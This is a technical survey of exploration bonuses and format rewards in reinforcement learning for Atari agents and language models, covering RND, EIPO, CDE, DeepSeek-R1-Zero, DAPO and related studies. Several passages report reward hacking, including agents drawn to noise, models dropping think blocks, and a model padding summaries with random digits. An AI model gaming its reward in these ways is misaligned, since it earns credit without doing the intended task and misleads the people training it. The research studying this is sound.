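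A small coefficient would have done little to weaken the bonus at the start of training, because the same study rescaled the advantages in every batch to a standard deviation of 1. When no attempt in a batch earns a task reward, the advantage comes entirely from the bonus, and the rescaling cancels the bonus's coefficient, just as group standardisation does in an all-fail group. In a side experiment on five Atari games with sparse scores, the study used an untuned coefficient of 0.01, and the bonus helped in four of the games. Because of the rescaling, a coefficient of 1 would have given nearly the same policy update on any batch without points.

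Ordinary games can also contain a noisy television. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent with a bonus for error in predicting the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions kept the error high because the agent could not predict whether its next step would carry it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus. On Venture, another game with few rewards, the same bonus raised the average from 0 to 1,712.

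An RND agent should be less drawn to the television, because RND's fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. But RND gave its highest bonuses for watching, and the agent did no better than one trained without a bonus. This is probably because every frame of noise is a new image, so the predictor has to learn the fixed network's output for a practically endless supply of them.

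### When the points were there anyway

The task reward can also stop guiding behavior late in training. Once the RND agent was collecting all the rewards it had learned to get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often stayed near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This resembles an all-pass prompt, because when every available course of action earns the same further score, only the bonus differs between them.

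Curiosity bonuses do more serious harm when there are still points to win. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map to isolate this effect in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. The agent earns 1 point for each step it spends at a spot near the top. A corridor along the bottom contains dots that move to new random positions in each episode, so they keep producing an RND bonus. The RND agent did worse than an agent trained on the points alone, because the corridor distracted it from a reward that was not hard to find.

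In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested how common the problem is. They added different bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The bonuses were RND, two kinds of pseudo-count (estimates of how often the agent has visited similar screens), and the method of Pathak and colleagues. They compared these with ε-greedy, a much simpler rule under which the agent takes the action it considers best except for a small fraction of random moves.

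In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. The advantage largely disappeared elsewhere. On the six other games that researchers class as hard to explore with sparse rewards, the bonuses were no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar they were clearly worse. Across the full set they raised scores in a few games and lowered them by about as much in others. Some of the differences were large, as these scores after 50 million frames show. The games here are chosen to show the range:

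| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-count (CTS) | Pathak and colleagues' bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the coefficients on Montezuma's Revenge. They tuned RND and one pseudo-count again on five other games, and the overall result did not change, which suggests that the choice of tuning game does not explain it. The best coefficient was 0.00005 for RND and 0.1 for one of the pseudo-counts, a factor of 2,000 apart. A coefficient indicates little about a bonus's influence without the size and spread of the values it multiplies.

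The comparison does not refute the RND paper's results. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), explains that the tests used only the RND formula and left out other techniques critical to RND's performance. Rainbow also replays rare and surprising experiences more often than ordinary ones, which may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. But the comparison does show that success on one game with rare rewards is poor evidence that a bonus is harmless on games with a regular score.

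### Decaying, mixing and constraining the bonus

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus over time. Chen and colleagues tested a version of RND whose coefficient falls on a fixed schedule, and across Atari games it outperformed RND with a constant coefficient. The weakness is that the schedule doesn't depend on what the agent has found. The bonus may run out before the agent reaches its first reward, as it can in Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, or it may keep distracting an agent that found the reward early.

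*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids choosing a single coefficient by training one network to represent many policies, each with its own balance between novelty and score. The policies share what they learn, so a reward found by one that mostly explores can improve one that mostly pursues points. The novelty measure compares the current situation with a memory of the same episode, which encourages the agent to revisit the whole environment in every episode instead of permanently ceasing to explore familiar parts. The method doubled the base agent's performance on the hard-exploration games and kept very high scores on the rest.

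*Agent57* (2020) added an adaptive mechanism that chooses which of these policies to favour as training proceeds, and the resulting agent beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the benchmark. The designer still picks the range of coefficients, but the mechanism selects among them in each game based on the agent's experience.

Training a family of policies takes a great deal of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that between 1 billion and 90 billion frames, Agent57's score rose from about 2,800 to 763,000 on Asterix and from about 3,100 to 253,000 on Alien. In a comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues, Rainbow with ε-greedy reached 5,722 on Asterix after only 50 million frames. The systems and test conditions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a family of policies is an inefficient way to learn a game that gives regular rewards.

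Chen and colleagues proposed to let the bonus influence only those choices that cost no points. Write $J_E(\pi)$ for the task reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, and $J_{E+I}(\pi)$ for the task reward plus the bonus. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi') = 0$$

The policy may pursue novelty as long as it earns as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a mixed policy, $\pi_{E+I}$, to pursue both rewards and a task policy, $\pi_E$, to stand in for the unknown optimum.

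A standard technique, the Lagrange multiplier, turns the constraint into a variable weight $\alpha \ge 0$. The mixed policy then maximises the discounted sum of

$$(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$$

where $r^E$ is the task reward and $r^I$ the bonus. At $\alpha = 0$ the two have their original balance, and at $\alpha = 9$ the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to the task. Training adjusts the weight by

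$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\, L(\pi_E, \pi_{E+I})$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size, and $L$ is a cautious estimate of $J_E(\pi_{E+I}) - J_E(\pi_E)$, the mixed policy's lead in task reward. If the mixed policy falls behind, $L$ is negative, so $\alpha$ rises and the task reward gets more weight. If it is ahead, exploration is evidently helping, so $\alpha$ falls. The algorithm alternates between the two policies, improving each with data from the other, and switches when the current objective stops improving. It updates $\alpha$ only after finishing a stage of training the mixed policy.

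Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They report a probability of improvement, roughly the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game. Ordinary RND had a 0.49 chance of beating an agent with no bonus, which agrees with Ali Taïga and colleagues' finding that gains and losses cancel out. EIPO's chance was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). Against RND with a decaying bonus, it was 0.59. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also held up against RND with a coefficient tuned for each game, which suggests that the balance needs to change during training.

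EIPO's average on the games where exploration matters most was about the same as RND's, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a considerable difference. A related method that only keeps the exploring policy close to the task policy did much worse on these games, averaging about 1.5 times the score of an agent without a bonus, compared with several hundred times for RND and EIPO. That makes sense if the task policy has never scored, because the exploring policy is then kept close to one that has learned nothing.

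The constraint protects only rewards that the agent already knows how to get. If neither policy has ever scored, both estimates of expected task reward are zero, so every policy appears to satisfy the constraint and only the bonus guides training. Chen and colleagues want this, because exploration is most useful at that stage. But the constraint would not pull the agent away from a noisy television before its first success. They acknowledge that EIPO can be no better than the bonus it uses, and their preliminary results with the bonus of Pathak and colleagues were less consistent.

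### Surprise as a reward for language models

Language models assign a probability to every token they write, which provides a ready measure of surprise. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) used it in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration) to reward unusual answers to mathematics problems. They had first tried sorting answers into cells by the model's internal representation of them and counting the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same few cells, so the counts could not distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

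They cite two other curiosity bonuses for language models from 2025. Bai and colleagues estimated counts with an extra module based on coin flips, and Gao and colleagues added a noise-prediction network inspired by RND. *CDE* needs no extra network for its main bonus, which is the average surprise per token in an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $q$:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

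This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a common measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. An entropy bonus, by contrast, depends on the whole distribution over next tokens and is the same whichever token the model happens to choose. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

The task reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The weight $\omega_t$ changes during training, $\alpha$ scales the surprise (it is unrelated to EIPO's multiplier), and $\kappa$ sets a cap. Dai and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 3$, so the bonus is at most a third of $\omega_t$.

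The paper introduces the cap to keep the bonus from dominating, and emphasises that the bonus cannot make a wrong answer's negative reward positive. However, a wrong answer's advantage can still become positive. The cap uses the absolute value of $r$, so wrong answers also receive the bonus, even when every answer in the group is wrong. In that case, GRPO's group standardisation subtracts the shared −1 and then divides out $\omega_t$.

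Suppose four wrong answers have surprise values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The cap reduces the last to 0.33. The advantages are then −1.46, −0.37, 0.73 and 1.10, whether $\omega_t$ is 1 or 0.01, so the two most surprising wrong answers get positive reinforcement at full strength.

The cap limits this effect in a way that Dai and colleagues do not discuss. With their settings, it takes effect at a surprise of one third, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.4. If every answer in an all-fail group is above that level, all of them receive the same bonus, and the group again provides no training signal. The bonus therefore pushes the model towards less confident wrong answers only until they reach a modest level of uncertainty. Moving away from confident errors may well be useful on a problem the model cannot solve, but nothing in the group distinguishes a promising new approach from an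 unlikely string of words.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with eight answers per prompt. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2% with plain GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. The bonus also kept the model less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones throughout training, whereas under plain GRPO this gap gradually disappeared.

The gain depended on how the weight changed over time:

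| Schedule for the bonus weight | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that strong early exploration matters and that the gradual schedules weaken the bonus too soon. The algebra offers another explanation. The weight cancels in all-fail groups, so a gradual schedule does not weaken the bonus there until the weight is almost zero, whereas abrupt removal ends it at once. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every schedule used the same standardisation. The differences are also small. Two of the four benchmarks are editions of the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than 3 percentage points.

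*CDE* includes a second bonus, for training with PPO, that behaves differently when the task is silent. Several copies of the value predictor's final layer, trained on different samples of the data, estimate how well an answer will turn out, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. Dai and colleagues add it to the advantage instead of the reward, and they cap it at a fraction of the size of the task advantage:

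$$\hat A = \tilde A + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|\tilde A|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B_{\text{critic}}\right)$$

When the model always fails on a prompt and the predictor has learned to expect this, the task advantage $\tilde A$ is close to zero, so the bonus is too. With four or more copies, average accuracy was between 48.1% and 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for plain PPO. These runs kept $\omega_t$ constant, the schedule that had cancelled the whole gain from the perplexity bonus. This bonus may have kept its gain because its cap is tied to the advantage. But disagreement among the copies also falls during training, so the bonus fades without any schedule, and no experiment in *CDE* tests the cap separately.

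## Format rewards in the first reasoning-model recipes, 2025

Wrong answers can keep receiving different surprise bonuses as long as their wording differs. A format reward usually has only two values, so it stops affecting training once every answer has the required layout. How much the model changes before then depends on what the well-formatted answers contain.

DeepSeek used a format reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, and many open projects then tried to reproduce the recipe. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company applied GRPO directly to a base model, one that has learned to continue text but has had no training on worked examples of how to respond. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags and its result between "answer" tags. The reward was

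$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

with the same weight on both parts. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, it ran test cases. The format part rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the think tags. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning clearly marked off so that people could read and analyse it, and otherwise left its content free in order to see what the model would learn by itself.

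The format reward did not prevent a large improvement, as accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Still, it is strange to give a secondary goal like format the same weight as accuracy. If each is worth one point, a correct answer without think tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them.

### Sixteen wrong answers

DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose all 16 are wrong and eight have the right format. The accuracy reward is zero for every answer, so the total rewards are eight ones and eight zeros, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A weight of 0.1 on the format reward would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of any reward term when the other terms are constant.

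The advantages depend on how many answers have the layout:

| Well-formatted answers out of 16, all wrong | Advantage with the layout | Advantage without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (no such answers) |

In the last row, the reward doesn't vary within the group, so it puts no pressure on the layout. An all-fail group then gives no gradient except from loss-side terms, which for R1-Zero meant a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. In practice the pressure fades gradually. If each answer has the right layout with probability 0.99, about 15% of groups still contain a layout error, which the update strongly discourages. At a probability of 0.999, 1.6% of groups contain one.

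A graded reward can keep separating answers even when all of them are wrong. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. If four wrong answers had shares of 97%, 98%, 99% and 100%, group standardisation would turn those small differences into a full-strength training signal, although no reader would care about them. In DeepSeek's tests, this reward slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people found the output easier to read. The tests do not show whether groups with only wrong answers caused the loss, which an ordinary trade-off between consistency and accuracy would also explain.

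### Recipes without a format reward

Some later projects dropped the format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer between the answer tags and 0 for everything else. With a suitable prompt, even the base model usually produced the right layout, and training on correctness alone quickly reinforced it. Preliminary experiments suggested that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could allow reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

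This correctness check also rewards format, because a correct answer outside the tags scores zero. But format affects the score only when the answer is correct, so in a group of 16 wrong answers, the well-formatted ones score zero like the rest. If a model never uses the tags, even its correct answers score zero, so a group can provide no training signal purely because of its format. The method therefore needs a model and a prompt that produce the required format at least some of the time.

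Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, compared ten base models of different families and sizes. They found that a strict reward for putting the answer in a box (a LaTeX command that frames the final result) discouraged exploration in models that were poor at following instructions, lowered their final performance and often led to overthinking. They rewarded only correctness and gave several of the weaker models simpler prompts. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.3% to 18.6% for Mistral-7B.

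Based on the group arithmetic, another possible reason weak models would suffer most is that they have the most groups in which every answer fails. In those groups, a format reward can teach only layout.

### Training on format alone

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the correctness reward. Every group then behaves like an all-fail group, so the experiment isolates the format reward's effect.

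They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. An answer scored 1 if it contained a box with valid mathematical content, correct or not, and 0 otherwise. For about the first 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as in a run that rewarded correct answers, and those steps accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After 100 steps, the format-only run had barely improved further.

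The plateau follows from the arithmetic. Format-only training raised the share of correctly formatted answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 87.3% to 96.3% at a sampling temperature of 0.6. If every prompt had the same chance of getting a correctly formatted answer, the share of eight-answer groups with no format difference would have risen from 34% to 74%. Both figures are underestimates because that chance varies between prompts.

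Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models. The table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (another competition). The last column divides the gain from format alone by the gain from correctness:

| Model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format's share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
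| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |

To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a length reward that peaks at half the maximum length and decreases on either side. It can raise an answer's total reward above zero only if the format is correct. Because lengths nearly always differ, answers still get different rewards once they all have the correct format. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, four well-formatted answers of about 610, 920, 1,230 and 1,540 tokens get advantages of −1.57, −0.14, 0.71 and 1.00, regardless of which is correct.

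The combined reward brought the 7B model to an average of 56.8%, compared with 53.0% from rewarding correctness. It also produced the paper's headline result of 40.0% on AIME 2024 with one of two training sets, and 33.3% with the other. Rewarding format alone gave 26.7% with either training set, the same as rewarding correctness. The test has 30 problems, so the headline result is 12 problems solved, four more than the eight solved at 26.7%.

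The shape of the length reward mattered. When Xin and colleagues instead added a reward proportional to length to the correctness reward, answers grew quickly and accuracy fell badly. By step 54, 52.9% of answers hit the length limit. The length reward took over even though the task reward was present.

### Where the gains came from

A reward that ignores correctness gives the model no information about which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from abilities the model already had. Before format-only training, the 7B model found a correct answer to 94.0% of MATH-500 problems when given 64 attempts at each, and the figure was the same after training. Xin and colleagues conclude that training made existing ability easier to use, and they expect the method to do little for weak base models.

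Some of the gain from format-only training may come only from answers being easier to score. On MATH-500 at temperature 0.6, this training raised the share of well-formatted answers by 9.0 percentage points and accuracy by 8.4 points. If only well-formatted answers could be marked correct, accuracy among them rose from 71% to 73%, compared with 78% when training rewarded correctness. On that assumption, nearly all of the format-only gain came from more answers being well formatted.

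The starting scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Xin and colleagues measured DeepSeek-Math-7B at 1.0% on MATH-500 before training, using a prompt designed for Qwen models, and format-only training raised the score to 27.4%. Zeng and colleagues measured the same base model at 19.4%, so much of the apparent gain was probably recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose gains from uninformative rewards mostly brought it up to the score it already had without the chat template.

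Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the scoring effect directly by grading the same outputs with two programs. The first was copied from public evaluation code, some versions of which accepted only boxed answers. The second also accepted answers stated in the text. Across four pairs of 7B base models and their trained successors, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared under the second program. The base models had often given the right answer in a sentence. At least three of the four successors were trained with Zeng and colleagues' recipe, so a correctness reward alone had led those models to box their answers.

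But on MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found almost no such effect, because both the base and the trained models boxed nearly every answer that the second program could read. So for mathematics, format training probably helped more by getting the model to finish than by getting it to box finished answers. This fits Xin and colleagues' observation that the untrained model's outputs were full of repetition, including strings of boxes, which mostly vanished within 15 training steps.

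Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually easy to improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it on several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. They report that a format reward raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 percentage points and a random reward by 21.4, compared with 29.1 for the true reward. Since the random reward produced a larger gain than the format reward, a gain on this model is weak evidence that it learned anything from a format reward.

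*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations. One is that clipping amplifies habits the model already has. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither fully explains Xin and colleagues' results. Training with their combined reward still produced an average score of 55.0% with clipping switched off. On three benchmarks they considered uncontaminated, rewarding format alone raised the average from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for rewarding correctness.

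### A small model that got worse

A small public experiment had the opposite outcome. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model about a fourteenth the size of the 7B one, and 100 problems from GSM8K with eight answers each. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer in answer tags. One run rewarded only the tags, and another gave 70% of the weight to accuracy and 30% to the tags:

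| Step | Format, tags only | Accuracy, tags only | Format, combined reward | Accuracy, combined reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| 20 | 0.968 | 0.060 | 0.645 | 0.223 |
| 40 | 0.998 | 0.037 | 0.743 | 0.268 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.838 | 0.325 |

Accuracy here is the share of outputs whose last number is the correct answer. There was only one run per reward, and the test set was small, but a fall from 23% to 2.5% is too large to dismiss as noise.

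Most of the fall in accuracy happened in the first 20 steps, while the format reward still separated tagged answers from untagged ones. This timing suggests that the reward's later saturation explains why the model did not recover, but not most of the fall. The experimenter suggests instead that saturation caused the collapse by removing the signal that protected accuracy.

The most obvious difference from Xin and colleagues' experiment is the model's ability. A specialised 7B model that can already solve most of the problems mainly has to present its answers cleanly. A 0.5B model has much less ability to fall back on if training disrupts its reasoning. The format rewards also differed: one required valid mathematics in the box, while the other required only tags.

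Figures from a related run suggest that before training, about 24% of the small model's tagged answers were correct, compared with about 28% of its untagged ones. Tagging more answers could therefore not have raised accuracy by itself, but it also doesn't explain a fall in accuracy to 2.5%, so the answers themselves got worse. The model may have learned to skip its working and go straight to the tags, though the experiment does not report answer lengths.

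How answers are extracted changes the size of the effect, though probably not its direction. A program that looks for the last number can credit the untrained model for untagged answers. One that reads only the tags would have scored that model at about 10% instead of 23%, making the fall look smaller.

In the combined run, which also rewarded accuracy, accuracy dipped slightly at first and then rose. Some of the run's groups must have contained both right and wrong answers, and the accuracy reward in those groups helped preserve the model's arithmetic.

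### Losing the think tags

R1-Zero's format reward accepted only one layout. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, used a reward that accepted any number of alternating think and answer blocks, or an answer block alone. In every run they report, the models dropped the think block and kept only the answer tags. The researchers had expected models to think on hard problems and skip thinking on easy ones.

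This usually lowered accuracy. The flexible reward led to lower scores than training that required a think block in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 85.5% instead of 92.4%, and Gemma-3 12B scored 86.4% instead of 94.6%. However, the models sometimes still reasoned without the think tags. In two of the paper's three sample answers, the model wrote its working inside the answer tags. In the third, it wrote only a number, which was wrong.

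The reward values help explain the result. A valid format added 3 points and an invalid one subtracted 4, a difference of 7. A correct answer added 3 and a wrong one subtracted 5, a difference of 8. The think block therefore had to improve accuracy enough to offset the added risk of a tag error. Qwen-2.5 7B's accuracy advantage of 6.9 percentage points on GSM8K adds about 0.55 points to the average reward. The longer format loses that gain if it is invalid about 8 percentage points more often than the short one, which seems quite possible early in training.

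Sanyal and colleagues then split the format reward into three nested parts:

- The easy part required a boxed answer.
- The medium part required the boxed answer to be inside answer tags.
- The hard part required a think block as well.

An answer that met the hard requirement also earned the easy and medium rewards. When the three rewards were equal, models learned the easy requirement first, within 200 to 300 steps, and then the medium one. The paper is inconsistent about the hard requirement, reporting in one place that the models never learned it and in another that its reward was the last to start rising.

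In the next experiment the three parts were worth 1, 2 and 4 points. The abstract says the loss of the full format persisted even at four times the weight. In the detailed results, the models still learned the easy part first, but the medium and hard rewards rose together after 150 to 200 steps. The incentive for the hard part was also less than four times that for the easy part. An advantage that subtracts a mean depends on the gap between meeting a requirement and failing it. Because failing any part carried a 4-point penalty, that gap was 5 points for the easy part and 8 for the hard one, a ratio of 1.6.

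In the last of these experiments, an answer could satisfy only one of the three formats, and all three earned the same reward. Every run settled on the easy format, while the rewards for the other two stayed at their starting values. A larger coefficient would not have helped much, because almost no sampled answers earned those rewards, so they barely varied within a group.

A stronger KL penalty kept the models closer to their original behaviour. With a coefficient of 0.1, a model learned to use the short format and received a high reward. With 0.3, it kept writing longer answers and received a lower reward.

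The breadth of these findings calls for some caution. The paper reports about 200 GPU-hours of total computation, with about 7.5 for a typical run of one model on one dataset. That is enough for roughly 27 runs, but the accuracy comparison alone lists 48 results.

Silent prompts can explain only part of the pattern. In an all-fail group, every answer loses the same 5 points for correctness, so thinking gains no accuracy advantage but still risks a broken tag. Such groups would push models towards the short format. But Sanyal and colleagues did not separate these groups from those with some correct answers, and the same trade-off operates in both. Their version of GRPO also used a mean-only advantage, so coefficients cancelling under group standardisation cannot be the cause. Most of their evidence concerns a more general tendency for models to improve first on rewards they already earn some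 of the time.

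## Dropping prompts on which every answer scores the same, 2025

In the spring of 2025, ByteDance and Skywork AI each published a training recipe that drops prompts on which every answer scores the same. Auxiliary terms cannot take over on these prompts because the prompts are left out of the update. ByteDance wanted every prompt in a batch to contribute a gradient, and Skywork AI also wanted to keep the KL and entropy terms from gaining weight.

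### Sampling until the batch is full

*DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a modified version of GRPO. Its filter, dynamic sampling, works like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 answers to each.
2. Count the correct answers to each prompt, and discard the prompt if the count is 0 or 16.
3. Add the remaining prompts to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 prompts, go back to step 1.
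5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

The ByteDance team noticed that the share of prompts on which every answer was correct kept rising during training. Each fixed-size batch therefore contained fewer and fewer prompts that contributed a gradient, which made the updates noisier.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and tested it on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts at each problem. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes brought the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. The team added the changes in only one order, so dynamic sampling might add more or less without the other four.

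Some of those eight points may come from removing groups in which only a length penalty separates the answers. *DAPO* subtracts a penalty from the reward that rises from 0 to 1 as an answer grows from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong and only one, at 18,432 tokens, is long enough to be penalized. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get 0.26, however small the penalty. The run that scored 42% still trained on such groups. Dynamic sampling removes them because it filters groups only by how many answers are correct.

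That detail is easy to lose when copying the method. The Skywork filter keeps any group with a non-zero advantage, which is equivalent as long as the reward depends only on correctness. Adding a format reward would bring all-fail groups back into the batch. (Wang later tested filtering against a harmful prediction reward.)

Dropping silent prompts requires extra sampling. If a share $f$ of prompts is silent, filling the batch takes $1/(1-f)$ times as many prompts on average, which is twice as many when half are silent and five times as many when 80% are. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this overhead. The ByteDance team do not say how many extra samples they needed, but they report that total training time hardly changed and that the model reached the same accuracy sooner, in fewer steps. They point out that the longest answers usually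 determine how long sampling takes, so additional answers can run alongside them. Measurements by He and colleagues at Skywork support this. Generating 1,024 answers took 375 seconds on 32 GPUs and still took 205 seconds on 256, because the batch could not finish before its longest answer. Running additional answers in parallel only helps developers who have spare hardware.

Predicting which prompts will give no gradient takes less computation than generating answers to find out. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained models to call external programs and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient. They skip a prompt if all its answers were correct in the last one or more passes through the data. For most of training, a prompt whose answers were all correct in one pass had all correct answers in the next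 more than 80% of the time in single-turn tasks and more than 90% of the time in multi-turn tasks. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects prompts without generating extra answers. Relying on past results is riskier for prompts whose answers all failed, because the model may still learn to solve them.

### A reason without an experiment

*DAPO* has no KL or entropy term, so its gain cannot come from weakening one. That argument matters for the Skywork recipe, in which He and colleagues filter at three points. Before training, they drop every problem that the starting model always or never solves, which removed 53.8% of the mathematics problems for their 7B model (21.4% all-fail and 32.4% all-pass). At the start of each training stage, they drop problems that the model always solved in the previous stage. They also remove silent groups from each batch during training.

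This last filter is the one that He and colleagues justify by the relative weight of the KL and entropy losses. It sets $f$ to zero in the formula from the first section, so a loss-side coefficient returns from $\lambda/(1-f)$ to $\lambda$. The arithmetic is sound, but they offer it as a rationale, not a measured effect. None of their 12 numbered ablations (experiments that vary part of the recipe) compares training with and without this filter.

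The closest experiment is a test of the KL penalty. They trained a 7B model for one stage with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued with either the same coefficient or zero. With the penalty, the policy quickly moved back towards the reference model and its AIME 2024 score improved little from then on. As printed, the formula for this experiment sums the KL term over all prompts in the batch, but the policy loss only over those that are not silent. If the code did the same, silent prompts also helped pull the policy back towards the reference model. How much they contributed is unknown, because no run applied the penalty only to prompts that were not silent.

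He and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from the final recipe. That left an entropy term, whose coefficient they adjust automatically during training.

### What a KL penalty does by itself

The usual estimate of the KL penalty for one token is

$$k = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the token's probabilities under the trained and reference models. Its slope with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If training has raised a token from 0.3 to 0.9, the slope is 0.67, and minimising the penalty lowers the token's probability again. If training has cut it from 0.3 to 0.1, the slope is −2, and the penalty raises it. At equal probabilities the slope is zero.

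When every answer to a prompt scores the same, the advantage is zero, so nothing opposes the pull of the KL term. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checks this on 190 mathematics problems for which all 512 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had received the same score. The KL term dominated the update on these problems.

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a small public experiment, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that length. The run used eight answers per post, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. Before the model had seen 1% of the data, it was filling the whole limit with random numbers. All eight answers to a post then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero.

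Oddly, a reward for brevity produced answers of maximum length, probably because Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, while an English token is usually several characters long. For a model that keeps reaching the 256-token limit, 256 digits come much closer to 20 characters than 256 tokens of prose do.

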